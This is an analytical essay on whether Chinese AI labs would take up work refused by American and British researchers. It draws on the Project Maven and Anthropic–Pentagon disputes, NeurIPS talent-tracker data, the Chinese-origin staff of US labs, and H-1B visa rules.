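# Would Chinese AI labs take up the work that Western researchers refuse?

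## What does the claim that China would take up refused work assert?

A collective refusal is an agreement among many employees of AI labs not to do a certain kind of work, or to stop work altogether. Smaller refusals have already happened. In 2018, Google employees protested against a contract with the US military until the company agreed to let it lapse. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) dates the start of that month's public quarrel over slowing AI down to his resignation. The usual objection to proposals to refuse work or slow down is that Chinese researchers will do the work if American and British researchers won't.

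DMMF, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported hearing the claim "If we don't build AGI, then China will" in nearly every conversation about delaying AI research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave senators a milder version in 2023, saying that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis). Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the US military, addresses lab staff directly. Starting from Google's exit in 2018, he argues that people who restrict AI in America only hand an advantage to the Chinese Communist Party. In The Washington Times, Lilla Nora Kiss of the National Association of Scholars cites estimates that China is three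 to six months behind, and concludes that with a gap that small, American hesitation gives China a strategic advantage.

Politicians and lab chiefs make this claim too. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that he spoke two days after Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down. Amodei accepts part of the claim. He wanted the US to slow down only as much as it could without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). In December, as Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), he backed a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

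### Models, chips and labs

An AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a lab runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. This takes computing power, or compute, which is measured by the chips a lab has for training and running models and the hours it can use them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the lab's help. Some labs publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Other labs keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier.

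Most labs at or near the frontier are American, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The main lab in Britain is Google DeepMind, Google's London-based subsidiary. The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), MiniMax and the AI teams at Alibaba and ByteDance. They trail the American frontier by some months and release the weights of many of their models.

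### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that China will do the refused work may mean any of three things. They may mean that researchers who refuse at home will join Chinese labs, or that Chinese labs will start projects only because Western labs dropped them. Or they may mean only that the American lead will shrink, because Chinese labs will carry on as before while American ones slow down.

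Absorption is extra work done in China because someone refused it in the West, as happens when people or projects move there. The American lead can shrink without any absorption. Suppose American labs lead by L months. For T months they work at a fraction s of their old speed, while Chinese labs work at a fraction p of theirs. If both sides had been advancing equally fast, the lead at the end is about L + (s − p) × T, in months of progress at the old speed. For example, if the lead is six months, the upper end of the range Kiss cites, and refusal halves American progress for a year while Chinese labs change nothing, the lead falls to 6 + (0.5 − 1) × 12 = 0, even though nobody has emigrated and no Chinese lab has opened a new project.

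Absorption would push p above 1. But Chinese labs learn from American releases, in part through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and they might slow down if they had less to learn from. If p fell to 0.75, three months of the lead would remain. A refusal in the West could then reduce the amount of work done in China.

Most of the people quoted above are making the claim about the lead. Altman, Kiss, Trump and Amodei all worry about relative speed, as does Sankar when he talks of an advantage. None of them predicts here that American researchers will leave for Beijing. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing usually say China would race whatever the US did. This is the most common version of the argument, and it rules out absorption, because a refusal would then add nothing to what China does. The claim that China will do a piece of work "anyway" is therefore incompatible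 with the claim that China will do it "instead", though the two sound alike.

How far the lead shrinks depends on how much work stops. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of safety regulation. In 2025, America had about ten times China's compute, and the rules under discussion would have added 1 or 2% to the cost of training. An American model that could have been 10 times as big as the best Chinese one would instead be about 9.8 times as big. Refusing one narrow task would probably have an effect of about that size. A general stoppage would have a larger effect because it would reduce s to zero, so the post's reassurance does not apply to it.

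### Which work can move at all

Some of the work that researchers might refuse has only one possible customer. A Chinese company cannot bid to run software on the Pentagon's classified networks, and an American engineer's refusal to work on American drone footage does not give China's military a new use for that footage. China's armed forces may well want similar tools, but they would want them whether or not the engineer refused.

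General capability research, the effort to make models better at everything, spreads much more easily. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that advances in AI spread through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of rivals' researchers. But Chinese labs already do this research, so to take up what Western researchers refuse, they would have to do more of it, with chips and people they are not using now. The claim about the lead is also strongest for this research, because it advances the frontier.

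The refused work might also be on a particular dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen or to break into computer networks unaided. A project of this kind might be small enough for one Chinese lab to take up after Western researchers refuse it. But doing the work in the West can help China more than refusing it. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Had OpenAI's staff refused that project, DeepSeek would have had to pursue the approach without that proof. Some dangerous capabilities also come with general ones (a model that writes good code is likely to be good at finding flaws in it), and staff can hardly refuse those separately.

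Safety research, meaning testing models and making them do what people intend, is an unusual case. Staff might refuse to do it if they thought their employer used it to make reckless releases look responsible. Hardly anyone who raises the objection would complain if a Chinese lab then took it up. The loss would be that the Western lab had less safety research than before.

### Who took over from Google and from Anthropic

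The two best-known refusals concerned the US military. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use machine learning to identify people and objects in drone footage. Google worked on it through a contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives played down the contract as worth $9 million while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Staff protested, at least a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

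The money went to other American organizations. Microsoft began Maven-related work in 2019 and Amazon's cloud division in 2020, for about $30 million and $20 million respectively, according to Data Center Dynamics. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* explains that both awards were subcontracts under ECS Federal's deals with the Pentagon. ECS Federal, which had earlier brought in Google, therefore had new suppliers. Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*, drawing on the Pentagon's inspector general, lists the awards that Maven itself made between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts for ECS Federal, one for a firm called MORSE and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University.

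Palantir was working on Maven by December 2019 (The Next Web, 2019). It has remained the main industry partner, and its contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Sankar, who treats Google's exit as a warning about China, therefore works for the company with the largest Maven contract on this list. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson is wary of the usual story that Palantir "took over" from Google, because public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon did next. Poulson also found that Google had since won a small military contract for processing aerial imagery. The handover was more complicated than the usual story suggests, but it took place among American organizations.

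The 2026 dispute moved faster. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the original project. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On February 27 the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never put on an American company, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to run its own models on classified systems (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). xAI had agreed four days earlier to let the military use Grok for all lawful purposes.

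OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is an imperfect example of taking up refused work, because Altman said it contained the same two limits. But it also allowed use for any lawful purpose, and Kahn found it unclear how both could be true. OpenAI made the deal even though many of its employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September, and that the Maven part had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy. According to a Korean summary of BBC reporting, the final removal was about two months behind schedule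 because so many systems had Claude in them (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). But Sankar said in October that the replacement had made no operational difference (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Google is back in military work too. Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, when ChatGPT and Grok joined it in August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Small defense startups also gained. In *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, Stone (2026) describes them getting sudden calls from generals and investors. The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. A judge in San Francisco struck down one in August as unlawful retaliation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes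 to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In both cases, another American firm was the first to take up the work. This is good evidence about what happens when one company refuses alone, but much weaker evidence about a collective refusal, which is meant to stop the next American lab from picking up the work. Because the Pentagon was the customer, neither case could test whether Chinese labs would take on general research that every Western lab had dropped.

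### Is the race worth running?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute the idea that there is an AI race. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. A military lead lasts only until the rival copies it, and the only way to make it permanent would be to use it to conquer China or cripple its research. Being first doesn't secure the market either, because customers switch easily between models. And because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up tends to make the followers faster too.

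A believer in the race can answer that even a temporary lead can matter. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, a head start of a few months might compound. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to hold the leader back while others catch up. This is a plausible forecast, but they also concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips, where the advantage lies more in factories and know-how than in ideas. The spread of knowledge also supports the believer's argument in one respect, because if Chinese labs are always close behind, American labs would quickly lose their lead if they stopped.

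Commentators still disagree about what the lead is good for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He then asks how a small advantage in frontier models becomes military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and logistics. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind the American ones and trying to win by putting them into factories, robots and drones sooner.

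Another reply, which does not depend on how fast China moves, is that a researcher who thinks a system would be ruinous whoever built it gains nothing by building it first. Mateusz quotes a passage that calls this a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively once either builds the system.

This reply depends on the premise that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Someone who trusts a careful American lab to run less risk, or who fears Chinese control of a working system almost as much as the disaster, will still want an American lab to build it first. In an invented example, a disaster has a harm of 100, Chinese control of a working system has a harm of 30, and either builder has a 20% chance of disaster. The example also assumes that building the system in America would keep China from building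 it. Going ahead then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Refusing causes no harm if China never builds the system, and has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 if it does. Refusing is therefore better if the chance that China builds it is below 20/44, or about 45%. If the American lab's risk were half as large, the threshold would fall to about 23%. The calculation understates the case for building by leaving out the technology's benefits, and overstates it by assuming that an American system would stop a Chinese one.

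Some also worry that talk of a race creates one. In early 2025, Mateusz found that China's leadership was interested mainly in particular uses of AI, and feared that an all-out American project would provoke a matching one. A commenter on DMMF's post, who had spent almost a decade in China, was unpersuaded, arguing that a country that is behind loses nothing by signaling restraint.

In autumn 2026, Trump described the call for an AI slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Beijing's hostility does not prove that China would reject every slowdown, because Amodei had also asked Washington in his essay to stop selling China powerful chips (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

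### What would have to be true

Researchers who refuse a kind of work because they object to the work itself are unlikely to move to China to do it. A move is more plausible for those who object only to a particular employer or to the US government. Colleagues who never refused anything, but lose their projects because others did, are the most likely to move. They would still have to prefer a Chinese lab to another American company, a startup or a job in a third country, and the lab would have to want to hire them and have chips for them to use.

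For refused projects to move to China, a Chinese lab must be able to do the work and not have been going to do it anyway. The lab needs spare compute and staff, or a reason to take them off something else, and it must want the result without having seen an American lab show that it is possible. No other Western firm can have taken up the work first. The period matters as well. Another commenter under DMMF's post thought it very unlikely that China could build AGI within a year, but probable that it could if left alone for a century. The claim is therefore a much weaker objection to a refusal meant to buy two years than to one meant to last forever.

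The American lead shrinks only if the refusal slows the American frontier, which it won't do if the people who stay make up the difference. Chinese labs must also slow down by less than American labs, so that p stays above s. Nothing else has to happen in China. But this is a reason against refusing only if losing those months of lead would do more harm than the refused work.

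## Where do the top AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

A Chinese lab would need people as well as chips to take up the work that Western researchers refuse. Most of the public evidence about top AI researchers comes from the author lists of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a yearly machine learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, traced where NeurIPS authors had studied and where they worked, and published the results for the 2019 and 2022 conferences as the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a new edition in September 2026. In all of these studies, a "top-tier researcher" means an author of a paper that NeurIPS accepted.

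### How the counts work

The analysts take a sample of authors, look up each one's education and current employer, and assign a country to each stage. They treat the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin, because they can find degrees on public CVs but can't look up passports. A Chinese-origin researcher is therefore anyone whose first degree is from a university in China, whatever their nationality. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, admits that this is imperfect, because someone who grew up in China but went to college in America counts as American unless the analysts can find out where that person went to high school.

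The 2019 analysis assigned each employer to the country of its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab counted as working for an American institution. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) counted researchers at American institutions by headquarters, but counted Chinese-origin researchers in China by physical location. Its sample also included graduate students, and a doctoral student who helped with one accepted paper counted as much as the professor who runs the group.

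For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Carnegie China traced the 10,280 authors who had a complete record of undergraduate and graduate study, according to the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). MacroPolo had used much smaller random samples. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results.

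A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, compared with about four for the 675 researchers in the 2019 edition. But people with complete records are not a random sample. If authors who trained in China fill in their profiles more thoroughly than others, the estimate of China's share will be too high.

### From 675 researchers to 10,280

In 2019, American institutions employed nearly 60% of top-tier AI researchers and Chinese institutions employed 10.6%, although 29% of all top-tier researchers had been educated in China. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers had left, with about 56% in the United States and 34% in China. By 2022, the share of top-tier researchers who had started out in China had reached 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

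The latest edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, reports that 57% of top-tier researchers in 2025 were of Chinese origin and 13% were of American origin. China employed 41% of all top-tier researchers, up from 27% in 2022, while the United States employed 34%, down from 46%. Of the Chinese-origin researchers, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022.

The table below compares these results with the earlier ones. The first two columns of figures show MacroPolo's original results, the next two show Carnegie China's, and the last shows a separate count by The Economist.

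| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022, as first reported | 2022, in the new edition | 2025, in the new edition | 2025, separate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | 58% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

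The two columns for 2022 differ even though they describe the same conference. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint of a New York Times story, gives 42% for the United States, and MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) gives 28% for China. Carnegie China gives 46% and 27% for the same year. The two versions nearly agree on where people studied, so they probably differ in how they assigned workplaces.

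Mixing the two versions produces some false trends. In Carnegie China's own series, the Chinese-origin share of top-tier researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points. Comparing the 38% in the New York Times story for 2022 with the roughly 36% implied by the counts in 헤럴드경제 for 2025 would instead suggest a small fall.

The number of researchers in the United States can grow even as its share falls. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025. If the number of authors per paper had stayed the same, the number of researchers working in the United States would have more than doubled, and the number in China would have grown about sixteenfold.

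### How China can employ the most researchers and still lose more than it gains

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures, which may seem to conflict with China's lead as an employer, compare the country of each person's first degree with the country where that person works now, rather than counting moves made in one year. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford in 2008 and stayed in California counts toward China's loss in 2025.

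헤럴드경제 reports that 5,903 of the 10,280 researchers took their first degree in China. Of those, 1,847 now work elsewhere, while 118 researchers from other countries work in China, which brings its total to 4,174. The United States educated about 1,370 of the researchers, lost 155 of them and gained 2,300 from abroad, for a total of 3,514. China loses nearly a third of its graduates but still has more researchers than the United States because it educated more than four times as many.

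About half of China's rise since 2022 came from educating more of the world's top AI researchers, and about half from employing more of those it educated. Researchers who had studied in China and either stayed or returned made up about 26% of the whole group in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. If China had educated its 2025 share of researchers but kept them only at the 2022 rate, the figure would have reached 32% to 33%.

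The 69% who work in China include people who spent years abroad and came back, but most of them probably never left, because researchers tend to stay where they did their graduate work. MIT Technology Review reported that, in the 2022 data, 90% of those who went to graduate school in China stayed in China, and 80% of those who did so in the United States stayed there. By 2025, around three fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The talent balance has shifted mainly because of choices people make in their early twenties, and much less because established researchers have left American employers. When Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions, 87 were still in the United States six years later, KrASIA reported.

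Very few people go the other way. The 2025 sample has about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and about 40 American-origin researchers in China, a ratio of about 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Researchers with a foreign first degree make up nearly two thirds of the top tier in the United States but less than 3% of it in China. Some of those 118 incomers to China may be Chinese citizens who went to college abroad and then returned home. Over the past two years, China has tried to attract more foreign researchers with a visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). An American or British researcher who moved to a Chinese lab after a refusal would be doing what hardly any of their colleagues have done.

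Chinese-origin researchers in America are a much larger group, and MacroPolo calculated what would happen if all of them went to China. On the 2019 figures, America would have lost 29% of its top-tier researchers and China would have more than doubled its number. With the 2025 counts, about 1,250 people would move. America would lose 36% of its researchers, but China would gain only 30%, because it already has so many. The 30% is an upper limit, since nobody expects all of them to go. The comparison suggests that American labs have more to lose from a large departure than Chinese labs have to gain, at least as a share of headcount.

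### Britain's place

Of the researchers Carnegie China traced, 312 (3.0%) work in Britain, compared with 487 in South Korea and 271 in Singapore. The University of Oxford and ETH Zurich in Switzerland dropped out of the ranking of leading institutions, while the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th. Britain does better on the attention its research receives than on the amount it produces. The research-data company Digital Science calls the country small but influential for its size (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*).

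These counts may leave much of Google DeepMind, Britain's most important AI employer, out of the British total. If Carnegie China assigned companies to the country of their headquarters, as MacroPolo's first analysis did, it counted DeepMind's London staff as working for an American institution. Britain's influence in a collective refusal would depend far more on DeepMind than on how many papers Oxford publishes.

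### Two other counts

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37% of them worked at Chinese organizations and 32% at American ones. It projected that researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued.

The Economist's sample is random, unlike Carnegie China's, but its 4,000 authors come from only 600 papers. Co-authors often work in the same country, so the sample provides less information than 4,000 people drawn separately. The margin of error on China's five-point lead would be under three points if co-authors were no more likely than strangers to work in the same country, and nearly seven if each paper's co-authors all did. The Economist's count alone therefore might not be enough to show who is ahead. Together with Carnegie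 China's larger sample, it makes a Chinese lead among NeurIPS authors very likely, though the lead may be smaller than the seven points Carnegie China found.

Digital Science counts a much broader group, using its own database of scientific publications. In July 2025, Ellis put China's total at 30,000 active AI researchers. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) gives a newer count of 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States. It is a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie China study. Researchers take years to train, so part of the jump from 30,000 probably comes from a change in coverage or definition. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, which also uses Digital Science's data, says China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. But 47% of China's are students, compared with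 about 30% in the West, and China still has fewer researchers per head.

China's lead over the United States is smaller among top researchers. By Digital Science's count, China has more than three and a half times as many active researchers, but by Carnegie China's count it has only about 1.2 times as many top-tier researchers. MacroPolo also looked at a smaller elite, roughly the top 2%, in the 2022 data. MIT Technology Review reported that 28% of this elite were of American origin and 26% of Chinese origin, while in the wider top tier Chinese-origin researchers outnumbered American ones by more than two to one. MacroPolo found that far more of the elite worked in the United States than in any other country. Since then, China has gained a lot of ground in the top tier and probably some among the elite.

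### What a conference can't measure

Universities fill most of the top places in the NeurIPS rankings. In 2022, Google came first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025, Peking University and Tsinghua University held the top two places, and Google, in seventh, was the only company left in the top ten. Google's fall does not show that it lost researchers, because it may have published less or grown less than the conference did.

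The Economist gives reasons to think the data overstate China's position. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to keep their methods secret. America's leading researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. A researcher who trains models at OpenAI or Anthropic and publishes nothing does not appear in these counts, even though a collective refusal would depend on such people.

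China's lead over the United States is small enough that counting researchers who could publish at NeurIPS but don't might erase it. The lead is 660 people in Carnegie China's sample, or about 1,650 when scaled up to all 25,677 authors. It would disappear if American labs employed 1,650 more of these non-publishing researchers than Chinese labs do. No one has counted them, but a difference of that size is plausible because American labs are much larger and more secretive.

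*Voices of Innovation*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, compared several lists of leading AI researchers using data up to September 2022. The most-cited researchers were more likely to work at companies than those who had published the most. Many leading NeurIPS authors hold posts at both a university and a company, according to AI World, so a count that gives each person one workplace leaves out the other.

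The harder problem with counting authors is that they aren't interchangeable. NeurIPS papers cover everything from new kinds of model to ways of compressing old ones, and many authors have never trained a large model. Much of the recent growth in Chinese AI education was also aimed at other kinds of work. Ma told the New York Times in 2024 that many of China's new AI degree programs dealt with uses in industry and manufacturing, and few with the generative AI behind chatbots (WRAL TechWire).

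A leading lab also needs few researchers. The Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 authors across the seven papers that describe DeepSeek's main models. Scaled up as before, Carnegie China's figures imply that more than 10,000 authors of NeurIPS 2025 papers were in China, enough for dozens of teams of that size. A Chinese lab is therefore unlikely to be stopped from taking up refused work by a general shortage of trained researchers. It might be stopped by a shortage of people who have led a very large training run, since that experience is hard to get outside the few labs that can afford such a run.

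## How much do American and British labs rely on researchers from China?

American labs employ many of the people who have led very large training runs, and a good number of the labs' researchers come from China. A broad refusal would need many of these researchers from China to join, and they are also the employees who could most easily move to a Chinese lab. The public evidence on their number comes from leaked lists, the credits for one model and conference papers, each of which covers a slightly different group.

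### What the staff lists show

In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named the first 11 researchers to join the company's new Superintelligence Lab. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan, reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by the New York Times. The Economist cites a leaked list of the lab's early staff that described half as being from China. Neither figure covers the rest of Meta's AI staff. With only 11 people, one different hire would have changed the share by nine percentage points, and "from China" could refer to birth, citizenship or education. Metz and Tan also repeat a joke told to new hires in Meta's AI division, that they should know two languages, Hack (the company's in-house programming language) and Mandarin. The joke suggests that the reliance extends well beyond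 one small group, but it isn't evidence of how far.

The Economist looked up 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15%, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The credits include marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers is probably higher. If half of those credited did technical work and they held nearly all the Chinese degrees, the share among them would be close to 30%. The count also misses people who grew up in China but took all their degrees abroad. Guesses from people's faces are no evidence of where they come from. This applies to the guess by social media users, recounted in ifeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), that at least half of the young Asian researchers beside Sam Altman at an OpenAI launch in April 2026 were ethnic Chinese.

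The larger samples come from NeurIPS. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report that Chinese-origin researchers made up 27% of top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2019. KrASIA reported 38% for 2022, and The Economist puts the figure at roughly 35% for 2025, about the same as the share with an American first degree. But these figures include university researchers. Of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at US institutions in 2025, 41 worked for companies. The other 46 were professors, doctoral students or postdocs, who could not take part in a refusal by lab staff.

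Sheehan told KrASIA that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. The same range is a reasonable guess for the big labs' research staff, but it is an extrapolation, and none of the lab figures covers Anthropic or xAI.

The American figures also don't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London or the smaller British labs. They may not apply there, because British labs hire under different visa rules and may draw more on European universities. Even a list of DeepMind's staff would not settle the question for Britain, because it would include people like Kaiming He, a Chinese-born scientist who helped invent one of the most widely used neural network designs and who is also a professor at MIT in Massachusetts (ifeng).

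### How many would have to join

A broad refusal becomes much harder if one large group stays out. Suppose a refusal would succeed only if half of a lab's researchers joined, and 35% of them are of Chinese origin. If none of that 35% joined, 77% of everyone else would have to. If the Chinese-origin share were 15%, as in the GPT-5 credits, the figure would be 59%. The threshold of half is arbitrary, since a dozen people who know how to keep a training run going might be able to stop a project that hundreds of colleagues wanted to continue.

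A refusal to do classified military work hardly depends on researchers from China, because security clearances normally go only to US citizens and labs can't assign most visa holders to that work. These researchers matter more to a refusal to do general capability research, because Chinese-born staff do a lot of it.

### What happens to a visa holder who resigns

The usual American work visa for a foreign engineer is the H-1B, which ties the worker to a sponsoring employer. Researchers with outstanding records may qualify for an O-1 instead, and multinational companies can transfer staff on an L-1. Meta received about 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025, second only to Amazon, according to Metz and Tan, but that number covers all nationalities and kinds of job. The lab figures don't separate visa holders from citizens and permanent residents, who can resign without losing their right to stay.

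A worker on one of these visas who leaves a job can normally remain in the US for up to 60 days, or until the authorized stay ends if that is sooner. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sets out the terms. A worker gets only one grace period per authorized stay, and it does not itself include permission to work. The Department of Homeland Security can shorten or withdraw it, though the law firm Seyfarth says immigration officials have rarely done so. The grace period covers resignations as well as layoffs. The government's guidance, *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), since archived as out of date, described the options for workers whose jobs end "either voluntarily or involuntarily".

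An H-1B holder who finds another employer in time can often start work as soon as that employer files a petition, without waiting for approval. The new employer could be a bank or a university with a suitable technical job, so a researcher who refused to work for any AI lab could still stay in America. Recent graduates working on student visas can be unemployed for a total of 90 days in their first year, or 150 days over three years if they get the extension for science and technology graduates, according to Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status*.

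On September 11, 2026, the department proposed abolishing the 60 days for workers on H-1B, O-1 and L-1 visas. De Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* that workers who lost their jobs could then become immediately removable from the country. In early November the Chamber was still urging the department to withdraw the proposal. Shen warns that workers would have to leave at once or rush to apply for visitor status, and that officials could not decide on a new employer's petition until they had approved the visitor application. The Chamber represents companies that want to hire these workers, so it has reason to stress the disruption, but the main effect follows from the proposal itself. A researcher could still change jobs by having the next employer file before the old job ended. Someone who quit on the spot over a matter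 of principle, or who was fired for turning down an assignment, would not have that protection.

Refusing an assignment while keeping the job does not start the 60 days. Visa holders therefore have a strong reason to prefer declining particular work to resigning, as long as they think the lab won't fire them.

A visa holder who refuses work and can't find a new sponsor could end up moving to China without wanting to. A Chinese citizen who has to leave the United States can always go home, but would need another visa to work in Britain or Canada. This gives some support to the objection that people would move, although American immigration policy would be much of the reason. Longer grace periods, or quick visas from other countries, would make such moves less likely.

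### The H-1B fee

The H-1B fee would do less to deter a resignation. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with new H-1B petitions. Officials soon limited the fee to workers outside the United States, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee that December. In June 2026 another judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)), and in July an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the case continued (Clark Hill's *First Circuit Reinstates District Court’s Order Vacating $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026)). In September, Trump extended the order for another year, but a judge in a separate case blocked it within two weeks. By late November, the government had suspended the fee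 during the litigation, according to AIP.

The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a second fee. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for each petition that counts toward the annual cap on new H-1Bs. The fee would apply to petitions filed in 2027 if the department finalizes it. According to the law firm Ogletree, it would not apply to universities, nonprofit research organizations or anyone moving an existing H-1B to a new employer.

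A researcher who already had an H-1B could therefore leave one American lab for another without triggering either fee. The first lab might have to pay if it hired a replacement on a new visa. That would make researchers who refuse work slightly harder to replace, but $103,265 is small compared with what the leading labs pay their best researchers.

### Suspicion of disloyalty

Visa rules affect Indian and French staff too, but suspicion of spying for China falls mainly on people with Chinese backgrounds. Sheehan and Zhuang describe growing pressure from 2018, with long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Several Chinese engineers and researchers described customs officers taking and searching electronic devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.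 The survey is five years old and covered academics, so it is only a rough guide to how lab employees feel now.

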